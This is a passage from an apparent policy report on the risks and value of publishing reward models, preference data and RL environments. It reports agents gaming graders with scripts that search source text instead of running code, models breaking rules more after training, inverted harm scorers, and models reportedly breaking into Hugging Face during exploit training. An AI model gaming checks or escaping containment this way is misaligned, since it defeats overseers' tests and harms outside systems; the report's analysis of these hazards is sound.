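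Lai and colleagues attribute this to judges that pick the right response for the wrong reason. In one example, a user says that they froze during a presentation. A judge correctly prefers the sympathetic response, but gives its bulleted list as the reason. A language model trained with this judge could learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and checked the judges' explanations against them, so these percentages partly reflect how Gemini assesses explanations.

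Training a model on preference labels alone may make the reasons it gives less sound, even as its accuracy improves. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to match the labels, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its share of unsound reasons rose from 40% to 47%. Training it to match the reference explanations as well cut that share to 29%. A dataset that records why the judge preferred a response may therefore help a recipient more than a dataset with only labels.

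*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that RewardBench scores were a useful but imperfect guide. A 7-billion-parameter reward model encouraged increasingly long responses, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length stable. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers a mathematical reason why accuracy isn't enough. A reward model can rank every pair correctly but score all the responses nearly the same, which leaves the language model with little to learn from.

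Some studies find that better scoring leads to better models. *RubricArmor* (2026) tested methods for writing checklists, and the method with the best checklists also produced the best language models in 13 of 15 comparisons. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) found the same pattern, but it used GPT-4.1-mini to apply the checklists during training and GPT-4.1 to evaluate the results, so the trained models may partly have learned to produce what GPT-4.1 models score highly. In *QUBRIC* (2026), changing the model that applied the checklists while keeping the checklists fixed made little difference. Good criteria may therefore matter more than the model that applies them, but a developer can find out only by training a model with the reward and testing it.

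### A harm score can become a target

Reward models have a distinctive hazard, because a score that helps a developer avoid something can also help someone seek it. The clearest example is a drug discovery system described in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), which proposed new molecules and used a predictor to reject toxic ones. As a test, the researchers made a small change, reversing the scoring so that the system sought toxicity. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of these molecules, and many of the predictions could have been wrong.

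Someone can reverse a language model's reward in the same way, because reinforcement learning trains the model toward whatever scores highly. They can also reverse a preference dataset by swapping the preferred and rejected responses. The danger depends on what information the scorer contains. The toxicity predictor contained information about how molecules affect the body, which the rest of the system lacked. An ordinary chat reward model mainly contains information about which responses people like, so reversing it would probably produce rude or useless text.

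A scorer trained to detect harmful requests or responses carries more risk, but its score may still not reflect whether dangerous instructions would work. Training a model to maximize that score could produce text that only sounds alarming, just as Lai and colleagues' judges rewarded lists instead of sympathy. This training could also remove refusals, but anyone can already do that with an open-weight model, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. A general model can judge whether another model has complied, so a published refusal scorer adds little.

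The drug-discovery result would apply most directly to a scorer that experts had trained to tell working dangerous instructions from faulty ones. Such a scorer could correct a model where the model lacks knowledge. A classifier built to filter dangerous documents out of pretraining data has a similar problem, because someone else could use it to collect those documents.

Before releasing a scorer like this, a developer could train a model on its reversed scores in a secure setting and have experts check whether the model's answers become more accurate or only more alarming. The experts should compare them with answers from a model trained using the best public judge. For a preference dataset, the developer should also read the rejected responses. In the Apertus data, three small models wrote 73% of these, and most are probably just poor answers. A safety dataset whose rejected responses came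 from a capable model without safeguards could contain much more useful instructions for causing harm.

### Seeing which values a developer trained in

The Apertus release shows how much outsiders can learn from preference artifacts about what a developer rewarded. The developers published a charter of principles, the instructions they gave the AI judge, and the preference pairs. According to their figures, Alibaba's Qwen models wrote about 76% of the preferred responses. The judge was also a Qwen model and wrote 21.6% of the preferred responses. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favored its own responses, though Qwen's responses may have been better. Anyone worried that a Swiss public model has absorbed a Chinese company's views can search the pairs for politically sensitive questions and read which answers won.

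The training record also shows how much the charter directly influenced the models, which someone who read only the charter could easily overestimate. In a short final stage, a judge read the model's responses alongside the charter and wrote suggestions, and the model learned to respond as if it had seen them. The smaller model went through this stage, but the released 70-billion-weight model didn't. The larger model's score for following the charter rose by 21 points during the earlier preference training, when Qwen judges scored responses for general qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

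The record also includes the developers' reason for choosing a Qwen judge over having the smaller model criticize its own responses. Self-criticism made the model follow the charter better, with a win rate of 73.2% compared with 67.4% using the judge, but it lowered the model's mathematics performance by about 3%.

A preference dataset shows the developer's preferences only on the questions it contains, but a reward model can score responses to new questions. An auditor could write two responses that differ only in which government they criticize, submit them in both orders, and see which the reward model prefers. Repeating this over many topics would reveal consistent biases. If the reward model follows principles, the auditor also needs the ones the developer used. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that NVIDIA used such principles to guide that model's behavior on safety and on questions about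 its own identity, and an auditor with only the reward model could miss those choices.

An audit of preference datasets and reward models shows what a developer rewarded, but not what the language model learned. Auditors should therefore ask the language model the same questions before and after preference training. If the reward model scores one political position higher but the language model's answers don't change, the bias may have had little effect. If the answers change in a direction that the preference pairs don't explain, another part of training is probably responsible.

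### Privacy and consent

Some preference data comes from the public. On LMArena, people ask two anonymous AI models a question and vote for the better answer. NVIDIA used part of a published collection of these votes to train its reward models, and reused the data and the method for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). It also used prompts from LMArena and from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, as starting points for its chat examples. People's messages can therefore influence many models they don't know about.

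Votes in a preference dataset reveal little about a person, but users' questions may describe an illness, a dispute at work or someone else's private life. Users may have agreed to publication by accepting the website's terms, but the people they write about have not. Removing names helps, although a combination such as a job, a town and a rare disease can still identify someone. NVIDIA used only the parts of the LMArena data that permit commercial use. This addresses licensing, but those conversations may still contain private information.

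The prompts are the most personal part of a preference dataset and may also be the hardest to replace. Xu and colleagues could easily generate new responses and labels, but they kept the prompts. Real prompts are valuable because they show what people ask and how they phrase it, but those same details can expose someone.

Publishing a reward model instead of the conversations behind it would expose much less text, although models can memorize some of their training data. However, auditors would be unable to check which examples shaped the model's scores. A developer that wants to publish conversations should ask users for that permission separately from permission to train on them. It should also remove conversations about identifiable people before release, because it can't recall them afterwards.

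## Reinforcement learning environments

A reward model scores a response on how it reads. For work such as repairing software, a developer can instead let the model act in an environment and check what it did. Unlike a checkpoint or a file of traces, an environment contains none of the skill it trains, so the recipient has to supply a model and pay to run its attempts.

### The parts of a coding task

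*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes 1,000 repository tasks that experts wrote for Surge AI, the data company where all three authors work. Each task gives the model a repository, a command line and a prompt, as in the earlier calendar program example, but here the prompt also lists detailed requirements.

The grader consists of two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the change is correct. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the original code and should still pass after the change, so they catch changes that break something else. The model has no access to the fail-to-pass tests, so it can't write code that satisfies only the cases they cover.

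One benchmark task in a similar format asked for a new feature in FastAPI, a toolkit for building web services, and listed 20 requirements. Requirement 18 was for two functions to belong to a particular object. Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, wrote both functions but placed them outside the object. Its code passed 121 of the 137 tests of the new feature and failed the 16 that checked for the functions on the object.

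Mehta and colleagues trained with partial credit. Their reward is the share of fail-to-pass tests that an attempt passes, or 0 if it fails any pass-to-pass test. The FastAPI attempt would earn 121/137, or 0.88, if it failed no pass-to-pass tests, while an all-or-nothing grader would give it 0. An attempt that passed all 137 fail-to-pass tests but failed one pass-to-pass test because it broke an existing function would earn 0.

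### Why difficulty matters

Partial credit helps because this kind of RL learns only from differences between attempts at the same task. The model makes a group of attempts, and training gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed under an all-or-nothing grader. The mean reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and training makes the successful strategies more likely. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't change.

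A model learns nothing from a group of eight attempts at a task if all of them succeed or all of them fail. If it solves the task with probability q, this happens with probability q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸, which is 43% at a success rate of 10% and 66% at 5%. The developer still pays for those attempts. Larger groups waste fewer tasks but cost more. At a success rate of 2%, 85% of groups of eight contain no success, compared with 27% of groups of 64.

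Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a model to succeed at a task at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A set of tasks therefore suits only models within a certain range of ability, as with NVIDIA's olympiad problems.

### What buyers pay

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to several of the 18 people Barber and Denain consulted. A complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Simulated websites are a separate expense. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts a simple copy of a website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. A copy can support hundreds of tasks. If it supports 300,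 a $20,000 copy adds about $67 to the cost of each task, and a $300,000 copy adds $1,000.

Exclusive rights cost four to five times the ordinary price, so a buyer of tasks that would otherwise cost $1 million pays an extra $3–4 million to keep them from rivals. A laboratory that accepts this price must expect to lose at least that much if a rival gets access. The premium also reflects the sales to other laboratories that the vendor gives up. It is evidence that the tasks are commercially valuable, but it doesn't show that they are dangerous.

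Exclusive deals don't stop rivals from buying similar tasks elsewhere. Kourabi and Patel think that Surge sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and that its environments contributed a lot to their models' progress.

### The bill for 1,000 tasks

Suppose a developer publishes 1,000 tasks that would cost another developer $0.2–2 million to commission. Training on them would cost a further $2.4 million, at the estimated $2,400 of compute per task. The release would therefore save the second developer between 8% and 45% of the combined cost of tasks and compute.

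Those percentages depend heavily on how the rebuilder trains. The compute estimate comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025). *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per task for each training run. It also assumes that a developer would use each task in five training runs. Mehta and colleagues trained on their tasks about once, with eight attempts at each. The table keeps the same price and tokens per attempt but changes the number of attempts and training runs.

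| Training plan | Compute for 1,000 tasks | Share saved if tasks cost $200 each | Share saved if tasks cost $2,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five runs, 64 attempts | $2,400,000 | 8% | 45% |
| One run, 64 attempts | $480,000 | 29% | 81% |
| One run, 8 attempts | $60,000 | 77% | 97% |

The release saves $0.2–2 million in every row, so the dollar figure is better to report. The $15 was the retail price of xAI's Grok 4. A rebuilder running an open-weight model on rented processors might pay much less, which would raise the percentages further. Erdil and colleagues wrote for Mechanize, which sells RL tasks, and used the high cost of compute to argue that laboratories should spend more on each task.

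The whole calculation assumes that no equally good tasks are already free.

### What expert-built tasks add to a strong model

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, a study Surge AI published in November 2026, measured the gains from five of the company's task sets. For each set, the researchers left NVIDIA's model unchanged and trained a small adapter (extra weights that modify the model's behavior), so they could attribute each gain to one set. The table shows one benchmark for each task set.

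| Task set | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Pro V2 | 86.9 | 92.1 |
| Requests with many constraints | MultiChallenge | 58.3 | 66.6 |
| Work in a simulated company | AutomationBench | 14.8 | 27.5 |
| Reading professional charts | Chartography | 39.4 | 50.6 |
| Questions about documents | GDP.pdf | 10.4 | 24.2 |

Surge built the last two benchmarks itself, and other groups built the first three.

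Some of the training carried over to different kinds of work. Training on the constraints set, which contained only single requests, carried over to the long conversations in MultiChallenge. Training on the document set raised the AutomationBench score from 13.5% to 21.5%, even though the set involved no business software. In one AutomationBench task, the original model converted invoices using exchange rates from memory, while the model trained on documents, which had been rewarded for looking things up, found the spreadsheet with the current rates.

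The training on documents had not rewarded obeying a company's rules, and the model trained this way broke at least one rule in 40.0% of AutomationBench tasks, up from 34.7%. Training in the simulated company, where the grader penalized forbidden changes, reduced the rate from 37.3% to 32.5%. A recipient may therefore gain a skill from an environment without the restraint that training with a different grader would have produced.

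The gains did not extend to every test. Training on the software set barely changed the score on SWE-bench Verified, another test of software repair (73.3% before and 72.8% after). It improved command-line work by 6.3 points when the model was connected to the computer through the same program as in training, but a different program reduced the gain to 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. Training on charts raised the Chartography score by only 0.2 points when the model had no tools, so most of the improvement probably came from using code to measure the charts.

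The November study doesn't give the number of tasks in each set, so its gains can't be compared with the cost of the tasks. In an earlier study, Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks, which together would cost $0.34–3.4 million at the usual prices. The model's scores rose on all six benchmarks they tried, including from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which tests the ability to add new features to existing software.

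Before training, Kimi's median failed attempt on DeepSWE already passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learned to finish its work, by checking every requirement and protecting what already worked, rather than learning new facts about programming. If they are right, many task sets could teach the same habits, and free ones might work nearly as well. Neither study tested this by training the same model on public tasks, and Surge has a commercial interest in the results.

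### Turning attempts into training data

A developer can fine-tune a model on another model's successful attempts instead of using an environment for RL. Trailing laboratories tend to prefer this, partly because large RL systems are hard to build. Fine-tuning also needs only one good attempt per task, while RL needs several attempts with different scores. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees added that fine-tuning is more practical when good attempts are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build.

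In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare OpenSWE, their new collection of 45,320 software repair environments, with SWE-rebench, an older public collection. They had the open-weight model GLM-4.7 try each OpenSWE task four times and kept the successful attempts from tasks it solved once or twice, which gave them about 13,000 attempts from 9,000 environments. They did the same with SWE-rebench and fine-tuned Qwen base models on the results. The table shows scores on SWE-bench Verified with one of the two agent programs they tested.

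| Source of attempts | 32 billion weights | 72 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 50.2 | 63.4 |
| OpenSWE | 62.4 | 66.0 |
| Both | 61.4 | 68.0 |

The smaller model scored 12.2 points higher when trained on OpenSWE than on SWE-rebench, an older collection, but the larger model scored only 2.6 points higher. These differences are a better guide to how much OpenSWE improves a model than the final scores are. OpenSWE's size may explain some of its lead, since the usable part of SWE-rebench had fewer than half as many environments.

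A developer should treat saved attempts as a separate artifact from the environments. Someone who receives the 13,000 attempts can fine-tune a model without running any environments or having a working grader. Withholding the attempts protects little if the environments are public and an open-weight model can solve them, because recipients can generate their own. If the environments are private, however, the attempts give outsiders training data they couldn't otherwise produce. Kourabi and Patel report that laboratories also save attempts from old RL runs and use them to train later models.

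### Environments built by other models

OpenSWE cost $891,000 to build, or $19.66 per environment, which is a tenth of the lowest usual price for a task. Models did most of the work. They read each repository, installed the software it needed, wrote a test script and revised it until it worked. This took about two weeks on 64 machines. However, many of the environments were too easy, too hard or faulty, so Fu and colleagues spent another $576,000 generating attempts and selecting good environments. This brought the cost to about $163 for each of the 9,000 they kept, which is much closer to the lowest usual price but still below it.

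*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes 807,693 environments that Alibaba's Qwen team built from pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a shared project. The system separates each change into the fix and its tests. An agent then writes a script that must fail on the old code and succeed on the fixed code.

Some agents satisfied this condition by writing a script that searched the source file for the new lines instead of running the program. Such a script would pass any attempt that contained the expected words, even if the code didn't work. Chen and colleagues added a detector that rejects these scripts while the agent is still working, so the agent has to write a better one.

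Developers have extended automatic generation to other kinds of tasks. *SETA* (2026) describes how to turn existing material into command-line tasks, and *ProgramGym* (2026) covers tasks in which a model rebuilds an entire program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. Each published method makes withholding tasks of that kind less useful, because others can generate their own. However, these methods can't use public data to reproduce a developer's unusual sources, such as a private code repository or records of how people use its product.

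### Why good graders remain valuable

Automatic generation has made tasks plentiful, but many of them have unreliable graders. The AI developer Reflection collected several million tasks for its Beam model and kept about one million. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), public environments were useful early on but needed extensive filtering before large-scale RL with a strong model. Reflection found the public command-line tasks too poor to use. Vendors' tasks were good but expensive, so the company also generated its own.

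Grading errors do the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose a model solves a task in 2% of attempts, and the grader wrongly passes 2% of the failures. About half of the rewarded attempts are then wrong, and training reinforces them along with the correct ones. If the model solved the task half the time, only about 2% of the rewarded attempts would be wrong.

Graders can also reject correct work. Fu and colleagues found a task whose description called for checking a full commit hash, the long code that identifies a version of a program, but whose tests accepted the first seven characters. They classified the task as unsolvable because a model that followed the description couldn't pass the tests.

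Reflection used several checks to find such problems in its command-line tasks. The reference solution had to earn full marks five times in a row, and a script that did nothing had to earn zero five times. An agent then tried to get full marks with a wrong or incomplete solution, and Reflection discarded every task where it succeeded. For repository tasks, other agents looked for reasonable solutions that the tests would reject.

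These checks are expensive, but so is training on bad tasks. Reflection's RL run used about 10,500 processors for four weeks, which would cost about $14 million at $2 per processor-hour. A list of the public tasks that passed Reflection's checks would be a tiny file, yet it could save another developer much of the filtering. Developers should therefore assess such lists as artifacts in their own right, even when every task on them is already public. A developer with a similar model would save the most, because Reflection also filtered tasks by difficulty, which depends on the model.

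### Offensive security and biology

An environment for attacking software lets a model practice finding and exploiting flaws, and a grader shows which attempts worked. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel, and V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each task gives the model the vulnerable code and an input that triggers the flaw, and the model must turn that input into a working attack.

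The grader uses a secret string that the model can read only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. A second model then checks that the attack used the intended flaw. No expert has to read the attempts, so a developer could use the tasks for large-scale RL as well as for testing. The developer can also switch the standard defenses on or off, and so could start with easier attacks and make them harder as the model improved.

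Such an environment would probably help capable groups more than beginners. In the original tests, which had a two-hour limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, but the open-weight GLM-5.1 solved only four. RL on the full set would have taught GLM-5.1 very little, because nearly all its attempts would have failed. This protection disappears as open-weight models improve, so before publishing hard tasks, a developer should consider who will be able to train on them a year later.

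The measured effects of security training vary with the model. Training on the hacking challenges that Wallace and colleagues used barely improved gpt-oss, which already had extensive training in similar work. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reports that open models fine-tuned on just 486 successful attempts outperformed strong baselines by up to 9.9% on three sets of hacking challenges. Models with less prior security training may have more to gain.

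Publishers have often released security tasks openly. CTF-Dojo includes a system that turns public hacking challenges into working environments within minutes. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepRed, an open-source set of challenges in isolated virtual machines. Anyone running the CyberGym test can download its 1,507 tasks, which use past flaws from 188 software projects, according to Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*. Many of ExploitGym's tasks started from CyberGym's material, so ExploitGym's main additions are its harder goal and its grader.

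The usual precautions address direct harm more than the risk of models training on the tasks. Wang and colleagues used flaws that developers had already patched, so the resulting attacks should work only on systems without those patches. But a model that practices on old flaws may also get better at exploiting new ones, just as Kimi's training on one set of coding tasks improved its work on others. Wang and colleagues also tested closed models through programs that give approved researchers access with the safeguards off. Those programs control who can use closed models without safeguards, but they can't stop someone from training an open-weight model on published tasks.

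Recipients also have to contain the model while it works in the environment. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were working on ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A publisher can supply an isolated environment but can't ensure that everyone who downloads it keeps it isolated.

Biology environments are harder to build because a computer often can't tell whether a procedure would work. Kourabi and Patel put the cost of a single experiment at hundreds to thousands of dollars. At $500 each, 64 attempts at one task would cost $32,000. Many experiments also take days. An environment that depends on a physical laboratory can't be copied like a file, although the results of past experiments can.

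Developers can avoid laboratory work by grading written answers. For example, the biology environment that Wallace and colleagues built for gpt-oss gave the model a web browser rather than a laboratory. The grader may be the most sensitive part of such an environment, for the same reason that an expert-trained reward model for dangerous instructions would be. Publishing the questions without the grader would withhold its feedback, but the questions could still show which steps matter. If the developer kept the grader on its server, recipients couldn't see how it works, but they could still train on its scores unless the developer limited their attempts.

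Before publishing a hazardous environment, a developer should compare it with the best public tasks in the same field, as with reasoning traces. In a secure setting, the developer should train one copy of a capable open-weight model on the new tasks and another on the public ones. It should do this with RL and again with fine-tuning on successful attempts, since many recipients could do only the latter. If the new tasks produce a clear advantage on tests that neither copy trained on, having a patch for every flaw in them is not enough reason to release them.

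## What developers publish and what they withhold

A developer's business currently predicts what it publishes better than the hazards of any particular artifact do. Universities and non-profits publish nearly everything from a training run. Most companies with open-weight models publish the final weights and a technical report, and sometimes a base checkpoint. Companies that mainly sell access to closed models publish none of the artifacts covered here from their flagship models. The table shows what had been published as of the start of December 2026. A dash means no known public release from that model's training run.

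| Developer and model | Final weights | Earlier checkpoints | Reasoning traces | Preference data | Reward model | RL environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA: Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 | Yes | Base | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Swiss universities: Apertus 1.5, October 2026 | Yes | Base and intermediate | Yes | Yes | Used a public judge | Tasks and code |
| Allen Institute for AI: Olmo 3, November 2025 | Yes | Base and intermediate | Yes | Yes | — | Tasks and code |
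| DeepSeek: V4, 2026 | Yes | Base | — | — | — | — |
| Moonshot AI: Kimi K3, 2026 | Yes | — | — | — | — | — |
| Alibaba: Qwen3.8, August 2026 | Yes | — | — | — | — | — |
| OpenAI: GPT, December 2026 | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Anthropic: Claude, December 2026 | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Google: Gemini, December 2026 | — | — | — | — | — | — |

OpenAI and Google also have smaller open-weight families. OpenAI published only the finished weights of gpt-oss, while Google publishes base checkpoints for its Gemma models.

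The closed companies used to share more training data. Anthropic published a large set of human preference comparisons in 2022, and OpenAI published 800,000 labels on individual steps of mathematics solutions in 2023. Neither company has published equivalent data for its current flagship models.

### The two broadest recent releases

NVIDIA is the only company with an entry in every column of the table. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* lists four checkpoints for download: the finished model in two number formats, the base model, and the generative reward model. NVIDIA released them with datasets, training recipes and RL environments.

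The list omits the intermediate checkpoints and the specialist teachers that NVIDIA distilled into the final model. Hosting all 800 or so pretraining checkpoints would take about 880 terabytes, so cost may explain their absence. There were far fewer teachers, and they would be useful to someone who wanted only one skill.

NVIDIA also measured what some of its new pretraining datasets add, which gives recipients more information than most developers do. It continued training a base checkpoint on 100 billion tokens, with and without synthetic questions and answers. Adding them raised the score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, from 30.8 to 41.9, but barely changed the average mathematics score. In a similar test, a dataset of factual questions raised the score on a multiple-choice version of the SimpleQA benchmark from 40.2 to 50.2. Some of these gains may come from practice with the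 test format. NVIDIA also compared training with each dataset to training without it, rather than to training with the best public alternative, so the uplift over what is already public could be much smaller than these gains.

In the Apertus release, Xu and colleagues published the base models, major intermediate checkpoints, and a checkpoint after each post-training stage. They also published the supervised fine-tuning data, the preference pairs, and the larger pool of scored responses from which they built the pairs.

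This release depended on decisions the Apertus developers made before training. They used only openly available data, excluded material with restrictive licences, and respected website owners' requests not to be crawled, including those made after the crawl. A developer that trains on text it has no right to redistribute can't publish the dataset afterwards.

Apertus also shows that a nearly complete release can have some controls. Anyone who downloads the final models or the post-training checkpoints must first accept an acceptable-use policy. This gives the developers a record of who agreed and a way to send them updates. The requirement is a weak barrier against misuse, since the licence lets recipients pass the weights on, but it could help the developers warn people about a flaw.

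### Which artifacts are scarcest

Reward models are the scarcest artifacts in the table, and only NVIDIA publishes one. This is partly because some developers don't train their own. Apertus used a public judge, and the Olmo 3 team trained directly on preference pairs. DeepSeek did train reward models for R1 but did not release them. General models with good instructions can now judge about as well as some trained reward models, so a reward model isn't valuable just because it is scarce.

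Intermediate checkpoints are also scarce for very large models. Apertus and Olmo 3 have at most 70 billion weights, about an eighth as many as Nemotron 3 Ultra. Researchers can therefore study how abilities develop during training in medium-sized models, but they mostly have to guess whether abilities develop the same way in the largest models.

Base checkpoints are more common. DeepSeek's V4 collection on Hugging Face lists V4-Flash-Base beside the finished V4-Flash. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025), a similar collection, includes a base checkpoint from July 2025. That base had 4,700 recent downloads, compared with 96,300 for the first instruction-tuned version and 220,000 for the reasoning version. Far fewer people want a trillion-parameter base than a finished model, but those who do can probably train it further, as Cursor did with a later Kimi model.

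Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2026 flagship, has no known base checkpoint. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, the company released the weights, a technical report, code for efficient computation, and tools for running agents at scale. The agent tools can help a recipient run RL environments, but the recipient still needs tasks and graders. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*, a page about the version it hosts, lists the size, collection and labeling of the training data as undisclosed.

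### Is practice becoming more closed?

Alibaba seems to be the clearest example of a retreat from publishing weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that the company launched its new flagship on 16 November and kept the weights private. Three months earlier, it had published those of its previous flagship, Qwen3.8, which also has 2.4 trillion weights.

The open release looks like the exception over a longer period. *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family* reports that Qwen3-Max, a 2025 model with a trillion weights, was closed like Alibaba's other Max models. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that Qwen3.7-Max was closed too, like other top Qwen models since late 2025. Alibaba then opened one Max-class model and closed the next. It published smaller models throughout, and Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*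 (2026) reports that the company promised smaller versions of Qwen4 soon.

Qwen's model card describes the published version of its open flagship, Qwen3.8, as text-only and unable to answer without first writing out its reasoning. The paid version accepts images, can skip the reasoning, and has built-in tools. The repository holds only post-trained weights. Qwen's list of open releases from February to August 2026 also contains only models, although Alibaba says there that it trained Qwen3.5 across "million-agent environments".

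Alibaba's reason for closing Qwen4-Max is hard to determine. Stan reports that Alibaba removed training data meant to improve attack skills, kept data for defensive security work, and added training to reduce the risk of the model helping with weapons. Сизов (2026), in *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*, connects the new safeguards with incidents that raised concern about the cyber risks of open-weight models. But Alibaba also sells access to Qwen4-Max, and publishing the weights would let other companies sell it too.

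Removing attack data would be most useful if Alibaba planned to publish the weights, since outsiders could then easily train the model to stop refusing requests. Removing the data may not eliminate attack skills completely, because training on defensive tasks can also improve those skills, as it did in OpenAI's distillation experiment.

Developers are becoming more open with RL environments. NVIDIA published 17 new training environments with Nemotron 3 Super and more than 70 with Nemotron 3 Ultra, although the second figure includes ordinary benchmarks.

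### Shared collections of environments

Many of these environments are in shared collections, which provide a common format for exchanging actions, results and scores with training programs. If 70 environments and five training programs all used different formats, connecting every pair would take 350 adapters. With a common format, each environment and program needs only one, for a total of 75.

OpenEnv, which Meta and Hugging Face launched in October 2025, provides such a format. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) describes its three basic commands. For a task such as fixing the calendar program, "reset" would load the faulty code, "step" would carry out one of the model's actions and return the result, and "close" would shut the environment down. Developers can upload environments to a shared hub, where others can see which tools each one provides and try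 the tasks by hand. This makes it easier to find a faulty grader before paying for a training run.

NVIDIA's collection, NeMo Gym, contains the environments and matching datasets it used to train its own models. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list tasks in programming, proofs, laboratory-style reasoning, web search, finance and resistance to jailbreaks. NeMo Gym can also measure how often a model passes each task, so recipients can remove tasks that are too easy or too hard for their own model. The company Prime Intellect runs a third collection, the Environments Hub, based on its Verifiers software.

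The collections are increasingly compatible. NeMo Gym can run environments from OpenEnv, from Verifiers, and from Aviary, a library that includes biology tasks. A developer that publishes an environment in one collection should therefore expect people to use it through the others.

An environment in an open collection is what economists call a public good, because one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can easily be kept from using it. Public goods tend to attract too little investment because whoever pays for one receives only a small part of the benefit. A company that sells tasks has little reason to give its best ones away. NVIDIA has more reason to share them, because it sells processors and every developer that starts using RL needs more of them. Outside contributors also add to the collection, and more than 30 joined for the Nemotron 3 Ultra release.

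A common format makes every environment that uses it more useful, including hazardous ones. For example, recipients might be able to connect an environment for practicing cyberattacks to their training program in an afternoon. Estimates of such an environment's uplift should therefore assume that recipients already have the shared software. Collections that mix benchmarks with training tasks also risk making evaluations less informative. Once many developers have trained on a benchmark's tasks, its scores no longer measure how well their models handle unfamiliar work.

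### What counts as open

Two standards aim to stop developers from calling a model open when they have withheld most of what someone would need to study or rebuild it. White, Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, sort releases into three classes:

- Class III, Open Model, requires the final weights, the architecture, evaluation results and basic documentation.
- Class II, Open Tooling, adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, as well as supporting tools.
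- Class I, Open Science, adds the training data, intermediate checkpoints, training logs and a detailed research paper.

Everything required for a class must also have an open licence. Developers classify their own models, and other people can dispute the result.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024 that drew on the same framework. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) notes that an April 2024 draft used 11 of the framework's components. The final definition requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the data itself.

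The table applies the March 2024 version of the framework and version 1.0 of the definition to each training artifact. Neither standard uses exactly these categories, so some entries are interpretations.

| Artifact | Model Openness Framework | Open Source AI Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Base and intermediate checkpoints | Class I | An example of what a developer might include |
| Reasoning traces and preference data | Class I, as training data | A description, but not the data |
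| Reward model | Not listed | Not listed |
| RL environment | Simulator in Class II, as a supporting tool; tasks in Class I, as data | Not listed |

A developer could therefore reach the highest class while withholding its reward model. It could also reach Class II by publishing an environment's simulator without the tasks, leaving recipients to do most of the work themselves. These standards show how much of a training run outsiders can inspect and reuse. They are a poor guide to uplift because a release gets the same credit whether its artifacts are far ahead of everything already public or far behind it.

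The framework also gives developers little credit for intermediate levels of access. White and colleagues don't count a component as open if its terms restrict how people may use it. They ask developers to document any limits on sharing sensitive data, but a developer that gives a hazardous dataset only to vetted researchers scores no better than one that withholds it from everyone. A strict reader could question Apertus's status, because its gated download requires users to accept a policy in addition to an open licence. Developers that want the top rating therefore have a reason to avoid controls that might be sensible for some artifacts.

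### What conferences ask researchers

Academic researchers also publish many environments and training methods. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist with their papers. One question is whether they describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The question lists pretrained language models, image generators and scraped datasets as examples, but doesn't mention RL environments, reward models or training code.

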